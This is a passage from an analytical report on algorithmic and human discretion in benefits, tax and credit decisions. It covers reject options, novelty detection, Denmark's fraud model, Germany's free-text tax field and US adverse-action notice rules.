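*V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1),

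where *V* is the total benefit the official can expect from the remaining cases. The difference is the value of saving an exception for later. Suppose there are two cases left and one exception, and that half of all cases would gain nothing from an exception while the other half would gain 10 units on average. A saved exception is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. Someone who would gain 4 should be refused today, but the same person should get the exception tomorrow, when there is no later case to save it for.

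The St. Louis records are broadly consistent with this. When the simple tree predicted transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send the household to a shelter instead if more households had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds were 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in the number leaving (about 4.4 households). Compared with Tuesday to Friday, the odds of a caseworker going against the tree's prediction in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays and 24% lower at weekends. The researchers caution that staffing, or a different mix of households on Mondays, could explain the weekly pattern.

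### Individual justice and equal treatment

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgement as the only way to achieve individual justice, which requires an official to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them.

Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains why a model cannot provide individual justice. Aristotle held that like cases deserve like treatment, but also that general statements cannot be right about some things, including human behaviour. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls the second idea particularised justice. Because a model gives the same output to everyone whose inputs match, it always treats a person as a member of a group, however small. Individual justice may require a fact that nobody listed in advance, or reasoning that earlier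 cases did not need.

People also have a claim to equal treatment, which needs rules. The jurist A. V. Dicey thought that judges should reach the same answer in identical cases by applying the rules strictly. Strict rules can help prevent cases like that of a Dutch student whose grant depended on whether an official had seen him arrive by car.

Much of this disagreement is about what makes two cases alike, which Aristotle's maxim leaves open. The maxim allows different decisions for Doug Straub and a man who could wander but never does, even if their records match, so somebody has to be able to look beyond the record. But once an official makes an exception, equal treatment requires the same exception for the next person in that position, even if a different official handles the case. Binns warns that uneven use of human judgement can itself create inequity.

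### Where discretion goes when software takes over

Taking discretion away from officials does not necessarily remove it from the system. Pääkkönen and colleagues point out that Alkhatib and Bernstein's theory mainly covers software working alone, while most systems combine software with people. They argue that people gain discretion where the rules leave uncertainty, an idea they take from Crozier's study of a French state monopoly. Strict rules there covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained the power to decide how and when repairs happened.

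In Virginia, jail staff have no formal part in the risk score, but they bring defendants to the interview it requires. Pretrial officers suspected that some staff falsely reported that defendants had refused, to save themselves the trouble of bringing them. Without an interview there is no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate.

Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest that designers should look for these points of uncertainty and protect the useful ones, so that people can correct the software's errors there. How they make the correction affects what others can learn from it later. In Virginia, the court can see from a written override that an officer disagreed with the result, and why. An edited CANS score in Wisconsin looks like any other score, so nobody who reads it later can tell that the form had no place for the child's illness.

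### What a replacement would have to do

Alkhatib and Bernstein argued in 2019 that software replacing front-line officials would have to consider what is new about a case, and what its decision might lead to, before deciding. They thought no system could do this, and they assumed that software would need retraining to change its criteria. That assumption no longer holds for all software, because language models can work through an unusual case in text before answering.

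This kind of reasoning would not be enough for the child in Wisconsin, because the record had no place for a future illness. A replacement would need a way to get facts from outside the record, by asking questions or letting people volunteer information. It would have to work out from the purpose of the rule whether an unusual fact matters, as the officer in Virginia did with off-the-books work. It would also need the legal authority to reach a result the form does not allow for, or a way to pass the case to someone who has it. When it made an exception, it would have to record the exception and the reason openly, leaving the original answers unchanged, so that the next person in the same position could get the same treatment. It would also have to look for unusual facts in every application, because many people who need an exception will not know they can ask for one.

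## What software can and cannot detect from the record

Caseworkers often find the fact that changes a case by asking a question. Software that receives a finished application has only the record, so it can only look there for signs that something is missing. Only some cases that do not fit the form leave such signs.

### Identical records get identical results

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and their records match in every field. Of these, 980 have no claim, and the other 20 are entitled because of a fact that the form has no place for. A model trained on the correct answers would give each applicant a 98% probability of having no claim, and the agency would refuse all 1,000, including the 20 who are entitled.

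The model's 98% confidence is accurate for the group, but it would be no lower for the 20 applicants, because the software calculates it from the same record. An anomaly score, or a second model that checks the first, would have the same limitation. A lottery could select some applicants for a closer look, but it would be no more likely to select any of the 20 than anyone else. If the form also collected a letter in the applicant's own words, the records would no longer be identical, and software that can process language could use the differences.

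An agency would have to review all 1,000 cases to find all 20 wrongful refusals, which is 50 reviews for each one. Even then, the reviewer would need information that is not in the record.

In some settings, people can detect things the record leaves out. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,893 patients who came to the emergency room of a large hospital system with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score for this condition uses nine facts about the patient. The researchers sorted the patients into 669 groups, each made up of patients with the same nine facts. Within the groups, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still helped predict, on average, which patients would come to harm. A formula that used only those nine facts could not have told patients in the same group apart, so the doctors were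 probably using something else, such as what they saw when they examined the patient. Most groups contained only a handful of patients, however, so the data could not show which patients most needed a doctor's opinion.

The doctors were not clearly better than the score overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) explains how experts can add information without outperforming an algorithm. An expert may use the facts in the record less well than an algorithm does, and so make more mistakes in total, but still draw on a relevant fact that only the expert can observe. No algorithm restricted to the record could supply that information. An official who sees only the information given to the software has no such fact to add.

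### Refusals produce little evidence

The example assumed somebody knew the correct answer for all 1,000 applicants. An agency usually knows only what it decided. If it refused all 1,000, a model trained on those decisions would put the probability of refusal close to 100%. If one of the 20 appealed and won, the training data would contain 999 refusals and one award for the same record, and the award would look like a clerical error.

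Mistakes in the applicant's favour are easier to find than mistakes against them. A bad loan ends in default, and a fraud check may discover an overpayment. But a lender never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid, and a person wrongly refused a benefit may simply go without it.

The gap in the evidence can also prevent a system from learning when to refer a case to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and passes some of them to human experts. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it passed the question on. If the model's first few checked answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop passing on questions at that level, and then it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a deliberately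 low estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level until enough expert answers have come back. The method assumes that the experts are always right, but an expert who worked from the record alone would confirm every refusal among the 1,000 applicants.

### Blanks, contradictions and repeated corrections

Without a trained model, software can list the fields that are empty or contain a known stand-in, such as a date of birth of 1 January 1900, as simple signs that an applicant's situation may not fit the form. But when every answer is compulsory, applicants have to enter something, and software cannot distinguish a plausible wrong entry from a right one. Universal Credit's form accepts generic bank details after three failed attempts, and these are a usable sign because the department knows which numbers they are. Some gaps are harmless, such as the blank middle names that led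 the American immigration service to reject asylum applications.

Software can also compare two databases and report where they disagree. A mismatch needs explaining, but it does not show which database is wrong. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, ran an anti-fraud scheme that stopped child benefit for families who, according to its data, had emigrated, though many had not. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports that 23,000 families wrongly lost the benefit. It also reports that the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that a lack of experienced staff led HMRC to remove the checks against payroll records. Those records could have contradicted the emigration data by showing that a parent was still earning a wage in Britain. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit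 fraud* (2026) adds that the watchdog thought HMRC was right to look for new methods.

Two databases can differ and both be right, as when a married couple has two addresses because one of them lives in a nursing home. If no database holds the missing fact, software cannot find it by comparing them.

A third sign is a field that people keep changing. If a system logs every change, software can count how often an answer moves back and forth. One Universal Credit claimant had to ask staff every month to correct his housing rate, and a count would have picked out his case. A count across all claims could also show which question causes the trouble. But people change answers for other reasons, including typing errors and attempts to find the answer that pays most. The Wisconsin child welfare staff who adjusted scores had learned to avoid raising suspicion. Applicants who choose the nearest option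 and keep it leave no corrections to count.

### Thin credit files

A record can be complete and consistent but still contain very little. American lenders rely on credit scores, which use a person's borrowing history to estimate how likely they are to default. Someone who has had only one or two accounts has what lenders call a thin file. Software can easily detect a thin file by counting the accounts.

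Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less accurate the scores are for such people. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised consumers, from 2009 to 2017, to property records and marketing data. Applicants who were refused a mortgage had no repayment record on it, so the study checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or credit card, in the two years after applying. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a borrower who repaid scores above one who defaulted.

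The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Applicants from ethnic minorities were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Overall, the AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

Better modelling did not close these gaps. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried separate models for each group and giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in training, but neither made any real difference. About half of the gap came from the contents of these applicants' files, which were more often short, limited to one kind of loan, or marked by an earlier default. Much of the rest was among people who had never defaulted. The researchers suspected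 that these people's first default was harder to predict, perhaps because their incomes were less stable. Adding data on payday loans did not help.

A good borrower with a noisy score loses out because the lender has to fall back on the average. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender with a single score *s* estimates a person's creditworthiness as

(*h* × *s* + *h*₀ × *μ*) / (*h* + *h*₀),

where *μ* is the average for the person's group, *h* is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of its noise), and *h*₀ is the precision of the group average as a guide to any one member. Suppose *μ* is 0, both precisions are 1, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate is above 0.5. An applicant with a score of 2 gets an estimate of 1 and a loan. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants, which divides the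 precision by 4.84. With that noise, the same score of 2 gives an estimate of about 0.34, and the lender refuses. A poor score moves towards the average too, so some bad risks benefit.

Researchers estimate that making credit scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. They also warn that the problem sustains itself, because people who cannot get credit cannot build a longer file.

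Models have improved since 2021, but they are still less accurate on unfamiliar populations. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table from labelled examples. All nine lost accuracy when the people in the test differed from those in the examples, for instance in income or region. Models trained on real tables were more accurate than those trained only on artificial ones, but their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

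When a credit file contains few records, the lender knows little about the applicant, so it is sensible to ask for more evidence. This does not help a borrower who lives on one harvest payment a year and has 12 old accounts, because that file has enough records that the lender would not be prompted to ask.

### Low confidence

Many models give a probability with each prediction, and an agency can send the uncertain cases to a person. This is the reject option. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for it in papers of 1957 and 1970. For a yes-or-no decision, let *p* be the probability that the applicant is entitled. A wrong decision costs 1 unit and a review costs *c*, which is less than half a unit. Refusing has an expected cost of *p*, and awarding has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The cheapest policy is therefore to:

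- award if *p* is above 1 − *c*
- refuse if *p* is below *c*
- send the case to a person if *p* is in between.

If *c* is 0.2, the software refers every case with a probability *p* between 20% and 80% to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software does not need the exact probability outside that range. For example, it makes an award whether *p* is 88% or 96%.

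Each of the 1,000 applicants has a *p* of 2%, so the rule refuses all of them unless a review costs less than a fiftieth of a wrong decision. An agency may reasonably decide that a review does cost less than that. If a wrongful refusal costs a family £5,000, the expected cost of refusing one of these applicants is £100, and a £60 review would be worth paying for. This assumes that the reviewer finds the missing fact. Methods known as learning to defer instead estimate how well the reviewer would do.

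Raising the confidence threshold for automatic decisions reduces the errors among them but sends more cases to review. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between real systems and the ideal trade-off into five parts: noise in the outcomes, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order, too little data, and changes after the system goes into use. Engineers can work on the last four. The 20 applicants are a case of the first, because the record does not determine whether they are entitled.

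Software can instead check whether the evidence for a group supports any single answer. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), most methods for withholding a prediction rely on confidence scores or on thresholds that users choose, and developers usually check the fairness of these methods only for broad groups. The paper proposes a method that makes no prediction when the data on a subgroup rule out both a blanket yes and a blanket no. Such a test could identify the 1,000 applicants, but only if somebody had recorded that 20 of them were entitled.

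### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), identifies two reasons a model can be unreliable, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous case, such as an applicant close to the borderline on several measures, resembles past cases that had different outcomes, so the model has plenty of evidence but the evidence conflicts. A novel case, such as an applicant with a combination of circumstances the agency has never dealt with, resembles few past cases or none.

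Conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers, distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. For each possible answer, the software assumes the answer is correct and calculates how unusual the case would be compared with past cases. It keeps the answer unless the case would be among the most unusual few per cent. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to yes-or-no decisions. If the software keeps one answer, it predicts that answer. If it keeps both, the case is ambiguous, and if it keeps neither, the case is novel.

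The method guarantees that if the user sets the error level at 5%, the set leaves out the correct answer in 5% of cases on average. Suppose there are 10,000 applications, of which 8,000 get one answer, 1,900 get both and 100 get none. About 500 sets should be wrong. These include all 100 empty sets and none of the 1,900 double sets, so about 400 of the 8,000 single answers are wrong, which is also 5%. But this is an average. If the 1,000 identical applicants are among the 8,000, the software can be wrong about all 20 misfits and still have an error rate of only 2% in that group. The guarantee also requires new applicants to come from the same population as past ones, and correct answers for the past cases.

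A model's confidence is a poor test of whether a case is unlike those it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model that can only tell cats from dogs. Given a picture of an aeroplane, the model may confidently label it a cat because the picture contains some feature that separates cats from dogs. Its confidence measures how sure it is about cat versus dog, not whether the picture shows either animal.

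Other detectors measure how far a new case is from past ones, usually by comparing the features that the model has learned to extract. Li and colleagues trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector of this kind could tell pictures of dogs from the familiar ones. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The model had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. By the same reasoning, a model trained to predict refusals needs to learn only the features that predict refusals.

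In November 2026, Wu, Hao and colleagues, in *CCD*, tested novelty detectors on tabular data, which resembles benefit and loan records much more than photographs do. They used 14 datasets whose rows came from different sources, such as different people or different courses, and hid one category in each dataset from the model. A good detector should flag rows from the hidden category and pass ordinary rows, including those from a source the model has not seen. The table shows the AUC for four methods.

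| Method | Ordinary rows from familiar sources | Ordinary rows from new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Distance to the nearest past rows | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Distance in the model's internal representation | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 0.82 |

All four detectors did worse with new sources, because rows from a new source look strange even when the case is ordinary. In one table, the model's typical confidence was 0.98 for ordinary rows from familiar sources, 0.51 for ordinary rows from new ones, and 0.76 for the hidden category. An agency that tested one only on the kinds of people it already serves would overestimate how well the detector works. Wu and colleagues' method leaves some known sources out of the training examples, measures how their ordinary rows score, and uses those scores as the standard for new sources.

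Wu and colleagues also offer a simplified account of why confidence misleads. In it, the model's probability of refusing a new applicant is

(*a* × *π* + *w*ᵣ) / (*a* + *w*),

where *π* is the probability of refusal that the model starts from, *a* is the weight on that starting point, *w* is the applicant's total similarity to past applicants, and *w*ᵣ is the part of *w* that comes from past refusals. For someone unlike anybody in the data, *w* and *w*ᵣ are close to zero and the answer is simply *π*. If the starting point is a 95% chance of refusal, a complete stranger gets a refusal with 95% confidence, and a rule that reviews only cases below 90% lets it through. Some other kinds of network become more confident the further a case is from their training data.

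Even the best method would produce many false alarms. If the scores of ordinary and unusual cases follow bell curves of the same width, a method with an AUC of 0.82 can use a threshold that catches about 74% of the unusual cases but also flags 26% of the ordinary ones. Among 10,000 applicants of whom 100 are unusual, staff would receive 74 unusual cases and about 2,570 ordinary ones.

Software would score many misfit cases as neither novel nor ambiguous. The 1,000 applicants' records are all alike, so no case looks novel, and nearly all of the applicants have no claim, so no case looks ambiguous.

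Another kind of alarm monitors a whole group of cases. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes one for tabular foundation models. The software briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a batch of new cases while staying accurate on cases with known answers. On familiar data, these two aims conflict. If they do not, the new data are probably unfamiliar, and the software raises an alarm. In tests on 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting shifts that harmed accuracy, and gave fewer false alarms over harmless ones. The mathematical proof covers only severe shifts, and its conditions did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked them. An agency could use such an alarm to find out that a new kind of claimant had begun to apply, but not to identify which applications needed a person.

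### Abstaining can widen the gap between groups

When software leaves uncertain cases to a person, its average accuracy on the rest usually rises, but the gain may not reach the people who most need it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with the condition already have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients without one, who are the most likely to need treatment.

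In tests on five datasets, average accuracy improved as the model answered fewer cases. In a task on pairs of sentences, answering only the half of cases where the model was most confident raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. In a task on hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell for the group with the lowest accuracy. The model was often confident when it was wrong about that group, so abstaining removed some of its correct answers and kept the mistakes. The gaps shrank when the researchers trained models to do equally well for every group, but this requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to.

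Later work found a similar pattern in income data. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a model that withheld its uncertain predictions still had false-negative rates that differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with white men and black women at the two extremes. A false negative means predicting a low income for someone with a high one, and a lender relying on it might wrongly refuse that person. A method that also withheld predictions at high risk of being unfair reduced the gap to 20 points but improved overall performance slightly less.

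The model can also do the opposite and send too many people from one group to review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a model's uncertainty tends to be highest for under-represented groups. Review could help these applicants if it means a careful hearing, but if it means weeks in a queue, they wait longer for the same money. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to put off people it would prefer not to serve.

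### Unusual households treated as suspicious

The agency decides what to do with a novelty score. In Denmark, the authority that pays most benefits, Udbetaling Danmark, uses machine learning to choose people for fraud investigations. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes one of the authority's models, Really Single, which checks people who receive extra pension or child payments because they live without a partner. The model repeatedly splits claimants by facts such as the size of their home and the number of people registered there, and picks out those who look very different from most others. Officials gave Amnesty International the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat.

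According to the authority's statistics, 54% of the cases its control unit opened in 2023 were legitimate. The remaining 46% is a high share for this kind of check, so the model did find wrong payments. It also led to investigations of many people who had done nothing wrong but lived in an unusual way. Proving that one lives alone is hard. An official of an organisation for older people said members had received letters asking how much time they spent with a friend and whether they ate together every day. The authority's own guidelines say there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting.

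Amnesty International argues that the model is likely to single out migrants, disabled people, older people and people on low incomes. It cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. Udbetaling Danmark denied that its models discriminate by design and said its checks have a clear purpose, are proportionate and comply with Danish and European law. It refused to supply the data Amnesty International needed to test whether the models flag some groups more often, so Amnesty International's argument is based on how the model works, not on measured results.

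Outlier scores can be used for purposes other than detecting fraud. Britain's rules give some tenants with unusual histories more help with rent, and an agency could use the same kind of score to find people who may be missing out on money and ask them about it. This would also produce false alarms, but the people flagged by mistake would only get a phone call they did not need.

One man who receives a Danish pension told Amnesty International that his municipality had written to say his marital status should be "separated". He and his wife had been married for 46 years, but they had different addresses because she was disabled and had moved to a nursing home. He had to sign a letter confirming that they were still married and did not intend to divorce. It is unclear whether a model or an official picked out his case.

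## Letting applicants say that the form does not fit them

Applicants often know the fact that the record leaves out. The Danish pensioner whose wife had moved to a nursing home explained his two addresses in a sentence once his municipality wrote to him. An agency can therefore find some misfit cases by letting applicants say that the form does not fit them.

### What a statement adds to the record

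Take again the 1,000 applicants with identical records, of whom 20 are entitled, and suppose the form now has a box that applicants can tick if they think an official should look at their case. Let *q* be the share of the 20 who tick it and *r* the share of the other 980 who do. Staff review 20*q* + 980*r* cases and find 20*q* wrongful refusals, so each one they find takes

1 + 49 × *r*/*q*

reviews.

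| Who ticks the box | Reviews | Wrongful refusals found | Reviews for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the entitled, 5% of the others | 59 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 5% of the entitled, 5% of the others | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

In the first case the box identifies applicants whom no analysis of the record could identify, because they have added information. In the second case it does no better than choosing applicants at random, and it misses 19 of the 20. The calculation assumes that the reviewer asks about the missing fact and can act on the answer. It also shows that an agency should worry at least as much about who ticks the box as about how many people do.

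### An option beside each question

The most precise design puts an "I cannot answer this" option beside every question. Applicants then only need to recognize that a question does not fit them, and the agency learns which question it was. The option should let them give a reason, since "this does not apply to me", "I do not know" and "the true answer is not on the list" call for different responses. If Nebraska's questionnaire had included an answer for people physically unable to wander, Doug Straub's assessor would not have had to choose "not present".

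The software also has to accept the application and keep its date while staff sort out the answer. Universal Credit's generic bank details allow this, but only for claimants who know about them.

Some applicants would say that a tedious question did not fit them just to skip it, and staff would then have to follow up with them. The option also does not help when the form leaves out the relevant question. The form did not ask the 29-year-old who had lived in supported homeless accommodation about exemptions from the shared-room rate, so there was no question to object to. A box for anything else covers that case, as long as someone reads what people write in it.

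### Germany's free-text field

German tax law gives taxpayers a way to have an official handle their return. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, the general law on tax procedure, a tax office may let software alone assess a return if there is no reason for an official to handle it. Section 150(7) requires such returns to have a place where taxpayers can enter information that they think calls for an official. Under section 155(4), an entry there counts as a reason, so the return has to leave the fully automated process before anyone judges whether the taxpayer's point is a good one.

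The government explained the field in a 2016 bill printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament. Taxpayers had to be able to give individual information that a machine could not process, in addition to the coded fields. The bill gives three examples of what they might write:

- a request to look more closely at a question of fact or law
- a statement that the return departs from the tax authority's reading of the law
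- an application for a discretionary decision that affects the tax

A taxpayer who leaves the field blank can infer that software may complete the whole assessment. The government saw no need to state on the assessment that no official had been involved, because the taxpayer's legal position is the same either way.

Software also flags risky-looking returns for officials to check, and the law requires them to check a random sample as well. The tax authorities keep the details of the risk filter secret so that people cannot tailor their returns to it. Taxpayers therefore can't tell whether an official would have seen their return without an entry in the free-text field, which is the only one of these triggers they control.

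In her Cologne doctoral thesis in law, *Die Mitwirkungspflichten bei der Datenübermittlung durch Dritte*, Kracht describes the field as a place for facts that fit none of the form's code numbers. She cites a comparison of the field to a right to apply for handling by a person, and links it to the right to be heard. Taxpayers can also use the field to contradict data that others have reported about them. Employers, pension funds and health insurers send figures directly to the tax office, and the law treats these as the taxpayer's own statements unless the taxpayer enters something different in the field.

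People who file online can check many of these figures first. Since 2014 they have been able to download the tax office's wage, pension and insurance data about them for the past four years and copy it into the return. In 2024, 81.1% of income tax returns arrived electronically. Someone who files this way can see part of the record, dispute it and get an official to look at the dispute before the decision.

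The field brings in an official, who still has to apply the same rule. Under the old Universal Credit regulations, no official could have counted one of Danielle Johnson's salary payments in a different month, however clearly she had explained the problem.

### How often taxpayers use it

According to Kracht, the share of German income tax assessments that software completed without an official rose from 3.5% in 2016, the year before the reform took effect, to 10.0% in 2019. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a written answer from the government to members of parliament, gives the share as 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024.

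These figures do not show how often taxpayers use the free-text field, because the 83.3% of returns that officials handled in 2024 also include those that the risk filter, the random sample or an official selected for checking. So far, the field has operated while officials still handle five returns in six, so many of the people who used it would have had an official handle their return anyway. Kracht cites a forecast that just over 25% of returns will be fully automated by 2030 if the trend continues, and about 33% if the technology develops as well as it could. An entry in the field will make more difference as the automated share grows.

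### When too many people tick the box

Tax advisers saw early on that they could protect themselves by ticking the box on every return. The Federal Chamber of Tax Advisers (Bundessteuerberaterkammer), which had called for the field, advised against this. In *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, a note on the 2017 forms, it warned that routine use would defeat the aim of automating more assessments and provoke a reaction from the authorities. It told advisers to use the field where they would once have sent a covering letter, and to include an explanation. This is a sensible test, because people rarely go to the trouble of writing a letter without a reason.

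The prospect of delay also discourages people from making an entry casually. SteuerGo's *Nachricht ans Finanzamt*, a help page from a tax software company, warns users that an entry always leads to a manual check and that processing may take longer.

In *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?*, a note for the accounting firm PwC, Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys (2025) point out that the free-text field on a tax return only looks optional. Taxpayers must give an explanation if they can see that automatic processing would otherwise produce a wrong assessment. They can do this in a separate letter, though the note recommends using the field or mentioning the letter there. A taxpayer who gives no explanation may have filed an incomplete return, with possible criminal consequences.

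German taxpayers therefore have a strong reason to speak up when silence would mean paying too little tax. Benefit claimants who receive too little have no comparable reason, because they don't risk prosecution by staying silent. The delay is also worse for claimants, who may need the money for rent, while a taxpayer can usually wait a few more weeks for a refund. If an entry holds up the whole payment, many claimants will accept a wrong decision rather than wait for a correct one. An agency could avoid this by paying the undisputed part at once and sending only the disputed part to an official.

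### The rule for German benefits

German benefit agencies work under a different rule, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. Birner examines it alongside the tax provision in the legal monograph *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens*. Section 31a also lets software decide a case alone if there is no reason for an official to handle it. The agency must then take account of relevant facts that the person has stated and that the automated process would not have found.

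The rule covers facts that reach the agency by any route, including a letter or a phone call, so claimants do not need to find the right box. But it does not require the form to have a box for such facts, and it does not say that a statement automatically takes the case to an official. A claimant who writes to the agency may learn only from the decision whether anyone took the letter into account, while a taxpayer who fills in the free-text field knows that an official has to handle the return. The tax rule is also easier to check, because an auditor can count the returns that had an entry and see whether an official handled each one.

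### Who does not speak up

Filling in a box to explain that the form does not fit is itself a small task, and the people with the strongest claims do not always manage it. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with an agency into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs include filling in forms, gathering documents, travelling and waiting. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and a feeling of losing control over one's life. Herd and Moynihan argue that governments often choose these burdens deliberately, to limit a programme without openly changing who is entitled to it.

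Applicants whose situation does not fit the form have more to learn, more to prove and more to worry about. Someone who once lived in a hostel has to find out that this affects the rate they get for rent. A couple with two addresses has to prove why they have both. A claimant may also fear that an unusual answer will look like fraud, which is a reasonable fear in Denmark, where unusual households can trigger an investigation.

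The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that putting applicants through an ordeal, such as a long queue, can direct help to those who need it most if people with less need decide the help isn't worth the effort. Researchers can test this by looking at who drops out.

In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied closures of the US Social Security Administration's local offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. They compared areas that had lost an office with areas that would lose one later. After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, but the number of people who received a benefit fell by 16%. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education.

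Suppose 40 out of every 100 applications succeeded before the closure. Afterwards there would be 90 applications and about 34 awards. If the ten people who dropped out had been typical, the area would have lost four awards, but it lost more than six. Either the people who gave up had better claims than average, or some who still applied sent weaker applications because nobody had helped them. In both cases, the extra difficulty of applying kept out people who met the agency's standard.

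Crowding at the neighbouring offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey. Staffed phone lines and service desks for people whom the form does not fit are likewise of little use if the queues are so long that applicants give up.

Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville studied a smaller obstacle in *Program Recertification Costs* (2021). Households on food stamps in San Francisco periodically had to complete an interview and finish renewing their claim by the end of the month. The office assigned interview dates effectively at random, so a household's date was unrelated to whether it was entitled to food stamps. Households assigned dates near the end of the month had less time to rearrange a missed interview or send in documents, and they were roughly a fifth more likely to fail to renew than those with dates near the beginning.

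Neither study tested a box on a form, but their results suggest that people with a good case may not take an extra step to state it.

Some people need help even to make a claim. Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa (2024), in *Precarious Experiences*, interviewed 11 Universal Credit claimants and surveyed 66 others, starting in late summer 2020. Three interviewees and 12 survey respondents, about one in five overall, had needed help with their first claim. The true share is probably higher, because some participants came through Twitter and a website for paid surveys, and everyone in the study had managed to claim.

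Many of those who need help rely on relatives, charities or advice centres. Watson and colleagues asked claimants about ways to make this easier, including formal access for a chosen helper and a screen that claimant and helper could view together. When a claimant's situation does not fit the form, an adviser who has seen many claims may also recognise that a detail matters, such as a stay in a hostel, which the claimant may not have thought to mention.

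An agency can learn very little from an empty free-text box. The form may have fitted the applicant, or the applicant may not have known what mattered or may have feared that writing something would delay the decision. A direct question about the most common exceptions will reach people who would never have written anything in the box.

### Reasons an applicant can check

Some people recognise a problem only when they see the decision, so the notice gives them another chance to speak up. To do that, it has to show what the decision was based on.

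American credit law goes further than most on this point. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant has a right to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which applies the act, includes a sample notice with a checklist of reasons such as "temporary or irregular employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Under the official commentary, a lender may not tick the closest entry if it is not the factor actually used. For example, a lender that counts only bank references must tell the applicant that bank references were insufficient, because "insufficient credit references" would mislead somebody with good references from a finance company.

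The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, applied this to algorithms in two circulars. In May 2022 it stated that a lender whose model is too complex to explain still has to give accurate and specific reasons. In September 2023 it added that using the sample checklist does not excuse a lender from this requirement. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, the lender cannot give insufficient income as the reason. If a model cuts a credit limit because of how a customer spends money, "purchasing history" is too vague.

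Circulars explain the law but do not create it, and in May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 of its guidance documents. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the two circulars, whatever their standing now. Congress put that duty in the act, and the warning against ticking the closest entry is in the commentary on the regulation, which is much older than either circular.

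The rule helps most when the lender's data are wrong. A borrower who learns that the lender counted a loan they have already repaid can dispute it. The rule helps less when the form does not fit the borrower, because an accurate reason can still hide the problem. For the borrower who lives on one harvest payment a year, "income insufficient" would be the true reason for the refusal, but the borrower might conclude that the lender had considered the harvest and found it too small. If the notice also gave the figure the software used, such as a monthly wage of zero, the borrower could see what had gone wrong.

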